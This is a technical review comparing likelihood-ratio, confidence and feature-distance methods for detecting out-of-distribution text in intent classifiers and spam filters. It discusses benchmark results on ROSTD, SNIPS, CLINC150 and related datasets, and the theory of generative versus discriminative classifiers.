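The title lowers the log-probability by 27 nats under both models, so its effect cancels. The standard wording of a book rating is 10 nats more probable under the familiar model than under the background model, because that wording rarely appeared undamaged in the background model's training data. "Coffee" is less probable under the familiar model than under the background model, which lowers the score of its request. The coffee request now correctly has the lower score.

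Both log-ratios are positive because neither request looks like damaged text. Zero is therefore not a natural threshold, and an engineer still has to set one using held-out familiar requests. The subtraction also doesn't remove the effect of length. A 16-word unfamiliar request with the same log-ratio per word as the coffee question would also score 10.

### A pretrained model as the background

Damaged requests only roughly resemble what users might otherwise say. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained large language model as the background model and a copy fine-tuned on familiar text as the familiar model. The log-ratio is then how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the text. Because both models start from the same weights, a surname or a chemical formula that is improbable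 under one is usually improbable under the other, so most of its surprisal cancels in the log-ratio.

The approach assumes that unfamiliar inputs are ordinary human language, which is a much stronger assumption than that they are uniformly random strings, and usually a better one. It also takes little extra work for anyone who has already fine-tuned a model. Zhang and colleagues mostly used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. A server can therefore keep one model in memory and score each text twice, with and without the added weights.

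#### Text from other sources

The first experiment used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, as familiar text. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-7B, the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and for an earlier detector that measures distances between RoBERTa features.

| Unfamiliar source | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | RoBERTa distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
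| Multi30K, image captions | 0.002 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RTE, sentence pairs | 0.063 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IMDB, full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the near-zero values by length, since the forum posts are much longer than the sentences and captions. This difference also makes the perfect scores less impressive. Flagging high likelihoods would have given an AUROC of 0.992 on SST-2, so length alone almost separates the two sources. The log-ratio is also summed over tokens. If fine-tuning gains half a nat per token, a 300-token post scores 150, and a 20-token sentence would have to gain 7.5 nats per token to match it. IMDB is better evidence, because its reviews are long too. There the ratio cut FPR95 from 93% to 0.1%, although the RoBERTa distance left little room for improvement.

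The raw likelihoods seem more likely to have come from the fine-tuned model than the pretrained one, although the paper denotes them with the pretrained model's symbol. On SNIPS, they separated five familiar intents from two withheld ones with an AUROC of 0.912, and a model that had never been fine-tuned on those five would probably not have given them higher likelihoods.

#### New intents

In the second experiment, the out-of-distribution inputs came from a source similar to the training data's but had different intents. The datasets were CLINC150, SNIPS with the GetWeather and BookRestaurant intents withheld, and ROSTD, which contains the annotator-written requests from Gangal and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues reran the older methods on the same data splits. The values are again AUROC.

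| Detector | Uses labels | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood, Llama-7B | No | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
| Ratio of two small LSTMs | No | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.883 |
| Contrastive learning | No | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.902 |
| Ratio, Llama-7B | No | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Ratio, Llama-13B | No | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.915 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

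The ratio improved on raw likelihood everywhere and did better than every other method that used no labels. An earlier study had found that a ratio of two GPT-2 models did worse than contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar texts close together. Zhang and colleagues attribute their better result to larger models. But scale does not seem to help much beyond seven billion parameters, since the 13-billion-parameter model did barely better.

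On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis detector with access to the labels did much better, with an FPR95 of 9% against 38% for the Llama-7B ratio. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 150 familiar intents give this detector much more information than the five in SNIPS or the dozen or so in ROSTD. The order of the results fits this explanation, but three datasets are too few to establish it, and the two detectors also differ in their networks and kinds of score.

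Lin and Gu's results support the same conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the intent labels, then measured how far a text's features lay from its tenth-nearest neighbour in the training data. They subtracted half the corresponding distance to Wikipedia text, which served as the background. This subtraction raised AUROC from 0.975 to 0.978 on CLINC150 and from 0.944 to 0.980 on SNIPS. The comparison with the Llama ratio is rough because the two studies may have divided the data differently.

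#### Where raw likelihood wins

For spam detection, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the familiar model on legitimate messages only. In a second version, they fine-tuned the background model as well, using spam.

| Collection | Raw likelihood | Ratio | Ratio, background tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
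| LingSpam emails | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |

Raw likelihood worked better than the comparison on the SMS messages and, narrowly, on SpamAssassin. Zhang and colleagues point out that SMS spam often contains deliberate misspellings to get past filters, and that the SpamAssassin emails are full of technical header lines. Because neither is ordinary language, the pretrained model also gives these texts a low probability, and subtracting its score cancels the low likelihood that would have flagged them.

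Length may also contribute to the SMS result. If spam messages are longer than personal ones, their raw likelihood will be lower whatever they contain. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026), one detector based on a model's internal representations had an AUROC of 0.919 on the full SMS spam data but only 0.530 on normal and spam messages of similar length. Another fell only from 0.890 to 0.828, so length does not explain all of the difference between the two groups. Saghir tested neither raw likelihood nor the ratio, and the matching discards many messages. A length-matched comparison of those two scores would show how much of the 0.960 comes from misspellings.

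The results in the last column of the table follow the pattern expected from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, since a background model tuned on spam directly estimates P(x|OOD). But tuning it requires examples of spam, and an ordinary classifier trained with such examples does equally well. RoBERTa, trained on both spam and non-spam SMS messages, scored 0.997.

A weighted version of the score, log P(x) − α log P_bg(x), ranges from the raw likelihood at α = 0 to the full ratio at α = 1. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) uses it to detect machine-written text, where perplexity alone wrongly flags formal human prose because it is predictable. The second model was GPT-2, fine-tuned on human writing. At the best weight, the correction raised the AUROC against New York Times articles from 0.838 to 0.992, but it made the detector worse at catching text from different generators. An intermediate weight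 might also help with spam, but choosing it well requires examples of unfamiliar text, which the unweighted ratio does not need.

#### Short questions

The ratio failed more seriously on questions to specialised chatbots. One test used MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, with problems from the MATH dataset as the familiar text. The ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.21 for general questions from SQuAD 2.0 and 0.13 for yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, so it usually ranked an unfamiliar question as more familiar than a mathematics problem.

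Zhang and colleagues blame the short length of the questions. Another possible cause is that developers often fine-tune chatbots with a loss on the answers only, so fine-tuning doesn't fit the probabilities of the questions. Zhang and colleagues have the fine-tuned model answer first, because its answers to unfamiliar questions are often absurd. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have one. Scoring the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.74 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.75 on BoolQ.

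That version did badly for a legal chatbot, scoring 0.39 and 0.13 on the same two sets, whereas the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.91 and 0.89. The paper recommends the answer-only ratio as consistently the best, although the other version did better in the paper's own tests on MetaMath. An engineer would have to test which version suits a given model, and would have to spend compute generating an answer before the system could decline the question.

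### Labels and access to probabilities

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all their models without labels, so the numerator of their ratio is the P(x) of a plain language model, not the sum over classes that a generative classifier computes. Gangal and colleagues used that sum in a ratio with small LSTMs, and this usually improved detection. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried this with a large language model. Kasa and colleagues trained transformers that model P(x|y), but from scratch and with at most 12 layers, and measured accuracy, calibration and resistance to noise. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* likewise used its class-conditional transformers only to choose labels.

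Such a test would be easy to set up. One would fine-tune a pretrained model with the label in front of each text, sum the text's probability over the classes, and divide by its probability under the original model. CLINC150 would be a good dataset to try first, because detectors that use labels have their largest lead there. Each request would need 151 passes instead of two, so detection would have to improve substantially to justify the extra computation.

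Access to the probabilities is a more immediate obstacle. Computing the ratio requires the probability of every token the user wrote, under both the original and the fine-tuned model, so a service that reports probabilities only for the text it generates is not enough. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) notes that proprietary models do not always expose token probabilities at all. Engineers who run open-weight models such as Llama or Mistral on their own servers can compute the probabilities under both models.

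## Which score detects unfamiliar text better, and on what kinds of text?

Two studies that compared density with confidence on text reached different conclusions. Gangal and colleagues concluded that the marginal likelihood P(x) from a generative classifier detects unfamiliar requests better than a discriminative classifier's confidence. Arora and colleagues, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found that density is better for detecting background shift and confidence is better for detecting semantic shift. Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies used different kinds of unfamiliar text.

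### ROSTD and the withheld SNIPS intents

Earlier tests of dialogue systems usually created unfamiliar requests by withholding some of the known intents from training. Gangal and colleagues wanted requests that people had written to be out of scope. They started from an existing dataset of requests with 12 intents, such as setting an alarm, cancelling an alarm and asking about the weather. They used 30,521 of them for training and 8,621 for testing.

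Annotators from English-speaking countries then wrote requests that fitted none of the intents. They saw five examples of each intent, could scroll through more, and had to write grammatical, sensible English. Two new annotators judged each request, which stayed in the dataset if both considered it out of scope. A third annotator settled disagreements. The resulting dataset, ROSTD, has about 4,590 unfamiliar requests, which Gangal and colleagues sorted by hand into six overlapping kinds.

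| Kind of request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified question | 33.9% | On what website can I order medication? |
| Subjective question | 28.0% | What color goes well with navy blue? |
| Action beyond the assistant's abilities | 20.6% | fix a pot of coffee |
| Question about the user's past actions | 12.2% | how much did I spend yesterday |
| Statement | 8.7% | I learned some good words. |
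| Speculative question | 6.9% | when is the next episode of General Hospital |

These requests concern new subjects (semantic shift), and many also differ in style from familiar requests like a command to set an alarm (background shift).

The other test used SNIPS. Gangal and colleagues kept intents that together covered at least 75% of the training requests and withheld the remaining one or two of the seven intents. This test is closer to pure semantic shift because the withheld requests come from the same collection as the familiar ones. The test set has only 700 requests, about 100 per intent.

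### Results on the two datasets

The discriminative classifier was a one-layer bidirectional LSTM initialized with pretrained word vectors. The generative classifier was a similar LSTM that ran from left to right. Gangal and colleagues also tested the local outlier factor (LOF), which checks whether a text's features lie in a sparser region than those of its nearest neighbours. In the version below, the classifier's training also pushed the classes further apart. The table gives the average AUROC and its spread, over five training runs for ROSTD and over five choices of withheld intents for SNIPS.

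| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.708 ± 0.037 | 0.935 ± 0.045 |
| MSP at T = 1,000 | 0.769 ± 0.040 | 0.943 ± 0.045 |
| Divergence from label frequencies | 0.958 ± 0.013 | 0.945 ± 0.044 |
| LOF | 0.956 ± 0.008 | 0.904 ± 0.065 |
| Plain language model | 0.954 ± 0.001 | 0.817 ± 0.059 |
| Generative P(x) | 0.974 ± 0.003 | 0.852 ± 0.072 |
| Generative P(x), best background correction | 0.982 ± 0.003 | 0.958 ± 0.027 |

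The background correction divides P(x) by the probability of the same text under a small model trained on randomly damaged requests. On ROSTD, the corrected score had an FPR95 of 7.4%, compared with 21.3% for the divergence score. On the 8,621 familiar test requests, these rates amount to about 640 and 1,840 false alarms.

On SNIPS, uncorrected P(x) did worse than MSP and LOF, which contradicts the paper's summary that generative P(x) outperforms the confidence and nearest-neighbour scores on both datasets. Only the corrected score was ahead, and its lead over the divergence score was 0.013, well within the spread. The paper reports a separate average for each score but not the difference between them on each split, which would be more informative because some choices of withheld intents are harder for every detector.

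The SNIPS lead also depends on how words were replaced in the background model's training requests. Drawing replacement words by frequency gave the 0.958 in the table, while the other two methods gave 0.942 and 0.924, both below the divergence score. Ordinary MSP had the lowest average FPR95, 16.7% against 18.5% for the best corrected score, although MSP's result varied by 18 points between splits.

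For the plain language model on ROSTD, two of the three replacement methods lowered the AUROC from 0.954 to 0.947 and 0.936, and roughly doubled FPR95 from 19% to 37% and 42%. These results contradict Gangal and colleagues' statement that the correction always improves on likelihood alone.

On ROSTD, the large gap between MSP and generative P(x) comes mostly from class imbalance. The divergence score uses the same classifier as MSP and has no model of the text, yet it closes 0.250 of the 0.267 gap. One likely reason is that a classifier with no useful evidence tends to fall back on the label frequencies. If 80% of the training requests belong to one intent, the classifier may give that intent a probability of 0.8 for a request it cannot classify. The MSP score is then 0.8, which indicates fairly high confidence, but the divergence from the label frequencies is zero, the strongest sign of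 unfamiliar text on that score. The SNIPS intents are almost equally frequent, so allowing for their frequencies changes little.

The paper describes ROSTD as harder than a test with withheld intents. That is true for MSP, but the plain language model did much better on ROSTD than on SNIPS, so the two datasets seem to differ in the kind of shift as well as in difficulty.

### Why the kind of shift should matter

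Arora and colleagues explain such differences with their division of a text into semantic features s, which vary with the label, and background features b, which do not. If the two groups are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x) ∝ P(s | y) P(b | y) P(y) = P(s | y) P(b) P(y) ∝ P(s | y) P(y),

where ∝ means "proportional to, across labels". The factor P(b) cancels from the label probabilities, however unusual the background is. The density includes both parts:

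log P(x) = log P(s) + log P(b).

A density score can therefore detect an unfamiliar background. But when only the semantic features have shifted, ordinary variation in log P(b) can hide that shift.

In a simulation that illustrates the argument, each input has 200 normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1. Two equally frequent classes have means of 1 and −1 in every semantic feature, and both have a mean of 0 in every background feature. Both detectors use the true distributions, so neither has training errors. When 40 features are semantic and 160 are background, a short calculation gives the approximate AUROC.

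| Change in the unfamiliar inputs | Confidence | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 20 semantic features lose their class signal and 20 background features gain one | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All 160 background features move by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Confidence depends on how far the sum of the 40 semantic features is from zero. The typical distance is 40 for familiar inputs and 20 after the semantic change, with a standard deviation of 6.3 in both cases, so the AUROC is Φ(20 / (6.3√2)) ≈ 0.99. Moving the background leaves the sum unchanged, so confidence detects that change no better than guessing.

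Density depends almost entirely on the squared distance to the nearest class mean. This squared distance averages 200 for familiar inputs (standard deviation 20) and 240 after either change (standard deviation 24), which gives Φ(40 / √(20² + 24²)) ≈ 0.90.

Arora and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the size of each shift. The simulation assumes the separation of features that the argument depends on, so only tests on real text can show how well the argument describes actual classifiers.

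### Fourteen pairs of datasets

In their tests on text, Arora and colleagues computed the MSP with RoBERTa, which has 110 million parameters, and the perplexity with GPT-2, a left-to-right language model of similar size (117 million). They fine-tuned both models on the familiar dataset, but used its labels only for RoBERTa. They classed two of the 14 dataset pairs as semantic shift and 12 as background shift. The table shows the AUROC for seven of the 14 pairs.

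| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Main shift | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 most frequent classes | News, other 36 classes | Semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| DBpedia, 4 classes | DBpedia, other 10 classes | Semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | IMDB film reviews | Background | 0.662 | 0.979 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | Yelp business reviews | Background | 0.575 | 0.987 |
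| IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Background | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | MultiNLI sentence pairs | Background | 0.756 | 0.967 |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs | RTE sentence pairs | Background | 0.765 | 0.680 |

MSP did better on both semantic pairs. Perplexity did better on every background pair except MultiNLI and RTE. Its AUROC averaged 0.879 over the 12 pairs, compared with 0.674 for MSP.

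MSP performed close to chance when the classifier worked well on the new text. RoBERTa was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on the SST-2 sentences it had trained on, so there was little reason to expect its confidence to fall. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) found that some detectors did worse than chance on the same pair of datasets. The paper suggests that the longer Yelp reviews contain more clues to the sentiment, which makes the classifier more confident. Arora and colleagues note that in such cases, adapting the classifier to the new domain may be more useful than detection.

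Only two of the dataset pairs test semantic shift, and on one of them, which score does better depends on the measure. On DBpedia, a collection of Wikipedia extracts, perplexity had a lower AUROC than MSP but a better FPR95.

Differences in text length complicate the background-shift results. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports average lengths of 230 tokens for IMDB reviews and 19 for SST-2 sentences. Counting words would probably separate these two datasets almost as well as perplexity did. Length can also affect perplexity itself, since a longer text gives the model more context. Saghir recommends checking whether a detector still works when the texts are of similar length, which Arora and colleagues did not do.

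Vocabulary alone also separates the background pairs. Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word counts, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar text, and it scored at least 0.967 on all 12 pairs. They intended it to estimate the best possible result, but on the news classes it scored 0.720, lower than MSP.

Another test is less open to these objections because it uses a single dataset, MultiNLI, whose genres share the same task and labels. Arora and colleagues treated each of five genres in turn as familiar and the other four as unfamiliar. Perplexity did better on all 20 pairs, with AUROCs from 0.606 to 0.927, compared with 0.453 to 0.592 for MSP. Perplexity's AUROCs were lowest for models trained on articles from the magazine Slate, perhaps because those articles are so varied that other genres do not look unusual beside them.

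Arora and colleagues also varied the size of each shift directly. They appended Wikipedia text to familiar SST-2 sentences and online comments to unfamiliar ones, and perplexity separated the two better as the additions grew from 25 to 200 words. In another experiment, they started with 40 familiar news classes and moved ten at a time to the unfamiliar side, which improved detection with MSP.

The advantage of density for background shift also depends on the classifier's size. RoBERTa with 355 million parameters distinguished Yelp from IMDB much better than the smaller version did, and almost as well as a language model of similar size. Arora and colleagues suggest that the larger classifier keeps some background information in its features. Larger models made little difference on the news classes.

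### Challenge data and deliberate manipulation

Challenge datasets contain inputs designed to expose classifiers' weaknesses. Arora and colleagues tested eight such datasets, one based on IMDB reviews and seven made up of sentence pairs, for which MultiNLI was the familiar data.

| Change to the text | Shift | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits that reverse a film review's sentiment | Semantic | 0.637 | 0.535 |
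| Antonym that turns a near-copy into a contradiction | Semantic | 0.553 | 0.045 |
| Numerical reasoning | Semantic | 0.758 | 0.275 |
| Template sentences with many shared words | Background | 0.550 | 0.983 |
| "and false is not true" added once | Background | 0.605 | 0.445 |
| "and true is true" added once | Background | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| "and true is true" added five times | Background | 0.516 | 0.196 |
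| A misspelt word | Background | 0.577 | 0.439 |

Perplexity did best on only one of the five background tests, so the kind of shift alone doesn't determine which score will work. The result also depends on whether the change makes the text harder or easier to predict. On the Length Mismatch test, which repeats a phrase five times, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196, so flagging low perplexity instead of high would have scored 0.804.

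The repeated phrases are easy to predict, so they lower the average surprisal. Suppose a pair of sentences has 30 tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats. The added phrase has four words, so five copies add 20 tokens. If the first copy averages 6 nats per token and the other four average 0.2, the average for the whole text falls to 117.2 / 50, or about 2.3 nats. The perplexity drops from 20 to about 10, even though the added text is nonsense. The antonym and numerical tests have a similar weakness, since their second sentence repeats much of the first.

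Arora and colleagues attribute the failures with short additions to how little the additions change the text. The result for misspellings is harder to explain, because a misspelling should make a text less predictable. An AUROC below 0.5 may therefore reflect some other difference between the test sets.

MSP avoided the extreme failures but was not a reliable alternative, since it exceeded 0.64 on only one of the eight tests. Arora and colleagues suggest that the classifier relied on misleading clues, such as words shared by the two sentences, and stayed confident when those clues no longer indicated the right label.

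These failures matter most when the sender has a reason to avoid detection, as with spam or abusive messages. People wrote or collected the benchmark texts for other purposes, but an adversary can search for texts that a particular detector misses. Low perplexity is then weak evidence that a text is familiar, because the sender may have made it predictable on purpose. Flagging unusually low perplexity as well as high would catch crude repetition, but not a text adjusted to fall in the normal range. An engineer facing such senders needs to test the detector on deliberately manipulated inputs and should not make it the only safeguard.

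### Later results on dialogue requests

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, repeated parts of Gangal and colleagues' experiment with more classifiers. The table gives the average AUROC over ten runs.

| Detector | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, LSTM | 0.737 | 0.817 | 0.909 |
| MSP, bag of words | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.915 |
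| Ratio of two LSTM language models | 0.977 | 0.835 | 0.914 |
| MSP, RoBERTa | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| Mahalanobis distance, RoBERTa | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.984 |

The poor MSP result on ROSTD was specific to the LSTM. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, reached 0.942, and RoBERTa's MSP was higher than any result in the original study. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on only five requests per intent, whereas the original LSTM had trained on more than 30,000 requests in total. RoBERTa's MSP still reached 0.921.

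Comparing RoBERTa with small LSTM language models puts density scores at a disadvantage, because only RoBERTa was pretrained on a large general collection of text. Zhang and colleagues found that the likelihood ratio of two Llama models had an AUROC of 0.994 on ROSTD, almost the same as RoBERTa's MSP. The large gap that Gangal and colleagues found between density and confidence disappears when both use pretrained models.

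Results on SNIPS depend heavily on which intents are withheld. The ratio of two plain LSTM language models scored between 0.900 and 0.940 in the original study, 0.835 in Podolskiy and colleagues' version, and 0.955 when Zhang and colleagues reran it. Zhang and colleagues always withheld the weather and restaurant intents, while the other two studies averaged over random choices. Podolskiy and colleagues report that scores fall sharply when one of two similar intents is withheld and the other is not, such as searches for film screenings and searches for creative works. They also suggest that the background model can still learn some of the meaning of the damaged requests, and that its training is unstable because the vocabulary is large.

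Some of the remaining errors come from the datasets. Podolskiy and colleagues found a request for the day's weather forecast among the unfamiliar requests in CLINC150, although weather is one of the familiar intents. A detector that accepts this request is marked wrong.

### Later results on background and semantic shift

Chen and colleagues tested the distinction between background and semantic shift on four dataset pairs of each kind. They again used RoBERTa for MSP and GPT-2 for perplexity, and added feature-based detectors. The table shows the average AUROC.

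| Detector | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.655 | 0.778 |
| Perplexity | 0.743 | 0.610 |
| Mahalanobis distance, pretrained features | 0.933 | 0.742 |
| Mahalanobis distance, features fine-tuned on labels | 0.723 | 0.885 |

As in the original results, perplexity was better at detecting background shift and MSP was better at detecting semantic shift. But for each kind of shift, one of the feature distances did much better than both.

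The last two rows also indicate that training on labels makes new classes easier to detect and changes of source harder to detect. To find out why, Chen and colleagues examined RoBERTa's features at several points during fine-tuning on SST-2. As fine-tuning progressed, it became harder to recover a sentence's length from the features, or to tell whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Detection of IMDB reviews also got worse over the same period. This supports the idea that discriminative training discards information that does not help to choose a label, and suggests that length was an important clue for telling these two datasets apart.

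An engineer rarely knows which kind of shift to expect, so Chen and colleagues put the two feature distances on a common scale and averaged them in a score called GNOME. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, GNOME wrongly accepted about 37% of unfamiliar texts under background shift and 36% under semantic shift. The distance on fine-tuned features alone wrongly accepted 81% under background shift, and the distance on pretrained features alone wrongly accepted 71% under semantic shift.

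At the same threshold, perplexity detected unfamiliar text much better than MSP for the two pairs of film-review datasets but slightly worse for two pairs of toxicity datasets.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Accepted by MSP | Accepted by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 90.5% | 64.7% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 79.2% | 7.3% |
| Tweets | Jigsaw comments | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| Jigsaw comments | Tweets | 96.3% | 96.8% |

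A score that ignored the text would accept 95%, so neither detector was much use on the toxicity datasets. Informal comments may vary so much that a change of website adds little to their perplexity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) reports a related problem, in which a model trained to summarise news had lower perplexity on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on its training dataset.

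Chen and colleagues' results for ROSTD conflict with the earlier ones. Perplexity accepted 87% of the unfamiliar requests as familiar, whereas raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.954 with an LSTM and 0.960 with Llama-7B in the other studies. The studies used different models and measures, and they also treated length differently, because raw likelihood penalises long requests and perplexity does not. If the unfamiliar requests in ROSTD tend to be longer, part of the original success of raw likelihood came from length. Gangal and colleagues report an average of 6.85 words for the dataset but do not compare the lengths of familiar and unfamiliar requests.

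The MSP results for ROSTD also differ between experiments. At this threshold, RoBERTa's MSP accepted 51% of unfamiliar requests in Chen and colleagues' experiment but only 1.8% in Podolskiy and colleagues'. The Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned features accepted about 1% in both, so MSP may depend more on the details of fine-tuning than the Mahalanobis distance does.

### Do class labels improve density under semantic shift?

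When the unfamiliar texts were withheld classes from the same source, both original studies found that MSP did better than uncorrected density, on SNIPS, the news classes and DBpedia. The studies appear to conflict mainly because of ROSTD, where the requests also differed in style and the LSTM's MSP was unusually poor.

Neither study isolates the benefit of modelling each class separately. The GPT-2 model used by Arora and colleagues had no labels, so a generative classifier may not share its weakness on new classes. The ROSTD results include such a classifier, but they mix semantic and background shift.

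The withheld SNIPS intents provide the closest comparison. Using labels raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.852 without a background correction, and from 0.940 to 0.958 with the best one. Both gains are in the expected direction, but they are smaller than or similar to the spread between splits. The later studies do not add to this evidence, because Podolskiy and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues in their rerun, used plain language models for the ratio, and Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 without labels. The evidence for class-conditional modelling under semantic shift is therefore limited to five splits of SNIPS and the AG News histograms of Yogatama and colleagues, who did not include a plain language model for comparison.

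## Do generative classifiers need fewer labelled examples, and does that help detection?

A company launching a new assistant may have only a few dozen labelled requests for each intent. Several studies have found that generative classifiers can reach a given accuracy with fewer labelled examples than discriminative ones, which would make them attractive at that stage. But those studies measured how often the classifier chose the right label, so they don't show whether P(x) also becomes useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs with fewer examples.

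### Ng and Jordan's theorem

Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes with logistic regression for two classes and n features. With unlimited training data, logistic regression reaches the lowest error that any weighted sum of the features can achieve. Naive Bayes also uses a weighted sum, so its final error cannot be lower. It is usually higher because naive Bayes assumes the features are independent and so counts some evidence twice, as when "Hong" and "Kong" each contribute to the score. But naive Bayes can approach its final error with a number of examples proportional to log n, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to n.

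The logarithm comes from the way naive Bayes estimates each probability separately, by counting. With m training texts in a class, the chance that one estimate is wrong by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²m). Two classes require 2n estimates, so the chance that any of them is wrong by more than ε is at most

4n exp(−2ε²m).

For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this gives m = 50 ln(80n), or 565 texts per class for 1,000 features and 795 for 100,000. Logistic regression fits all its weights jointly. The bound on its excess error is of order √((n/m) log(m/n)), so 100 times as many features require 100 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

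Accurate probabilities lead to accurate labels only under further assumptions. Neither class can be extremely rare, and no feature can have a probability close to 0 or 1 in either class. A fixed share of the features must also differ between the classes, so that the total score grows with n as fast as the accumulated errors do. The score must also rarely fall close to zero, where a small error changes the label. Text fits these conditions poorly, since most words occur in very few texts, and for a word with a true frequency of 0.001, an error of 0.1 is 100 times that frequency. The theorem therefore gives a possible reason for naive Bayes to learn quickly, but an engineer cannot use it to calculate how many labelled requests an assistant needs.

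Statisticians describe this trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains with unlimited data because the model has the wrong form, and variance is the error caused by random differences between training samples. The independence assumption adds bias but reduces variance, because naive Bayes does not have to estimate how the features depend on each other. The reduction in variance outweighs the added bias when there are few examples, but not when there are many.

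Modelling P(x|y) does not by itself guarantee this advantage. Ng and Jordan contrast their result with a 1975 analysis by Bradley Efron, who found a much smaller difference between logistic regression and a generative classifier. Efron's generative model estimated how every pair of features varied together, which takes at least on the order of n examples, where n is the number of features. Neural language models also do not assume that features are independent, so the theorem does not cover them.

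#### Xue and Titterington's challenge

Ng and Jordan tested their prediction on 15 small datasets, none of them text, and the results mostly agreed with it. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up with naive Bayes, which they attribute mainly to a lack of data. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, repeated the experiments. On all eight datasets with continuous features, they found that the generative classifier was more accurate with small training sets and the discriminative one with larger sets, but this happened on only three of the seven datasets with discrete features. When they replaced the independence assumption with a full covariance matrix, the pattern appeared on six of the eight continuous datasets.

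Xue and Titterington also simulated 16 datasets. When the data matched the assumptions of a generative classifier, that classifier did best at every training size they tried. When the data strongly violated the assumptions, logistic regression generally did better, and the generative classifiers showed no convincing advantage even at small training sizes. They conclude that the choice should depend on whether one is more confident in the model of P(x, y) or the model of P(y|x).

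The simulations had only two features, so they could not test how the number of examples needed grows with the number of features. They are better evidence against treating the crossover as a general law than against the theorem.

### Small training sets and LSTMs

Yogatama and colleagues tested whether the same pattern occurs with LSTMs by training them on 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 examples per class from six datasets. The shared generative LSTM was almost always more accurate than the discriminative one, except on AG News. It also did better than naive Bayes at these training sizes, although it doesn't assume that words are independent.

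With the full training sets, the discriminative LSTM was more accurate on all six datasets.

| Dataset | Discriminative LSTM | Shared generative LSTM | Independent generative LSTMs | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.1% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| Sogou news | 94.9% | 90.3% | 93.5% | 86.3% |
| Yelp, two classes | 92.6% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Yelp, five classes | 59.6% | 52.7% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
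| DBpedia | 98.7% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Yahoo questions | 73.7% | 69.3% | 70.5% | 68.7% |

Ding and Gimpel (2019), in *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification*, repeated the comparison with more training sizes. The discriminative classifier tended to do best from roughly 5,000 to 10,000 examples per class. The next table gives the standard generative classifier's lead in percentage points, calculated from their reported differences. Negative numbers mean the discriminative classifier was ahead.

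| Examples per class | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5.1 | +30.7 |
| 20 | −5.8 | +38.5 |
| 100 | +6.2 | +15.7 |
| 1,000 | +6.0 | −0.9 |
| All | +0.2 | −2.0 |

The size of the advantage depends on the dataset and the implementation, since AG News was the exception for Yogatama and colleagues, but the generative classifier did better on it in Ding and Gimpel's experiments at 100 and 1,000 examples per class. Ding and Gimpel used a slightly different LSTM, a different optimiser and only the first 80 tokens of each text.

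Generative classifiers likely learn fast partly because a 50-word news item provides 50 words to predict but only one label. Sharing one LSTM across classes may also help, because the label only changes the LSTM's word probabilities and so leaves little to learn about each class, but this cannot be the main explanation. Ding and Gimpel note that independent LSTMs, which learn a whole network per class, performed similarly across training sizes.

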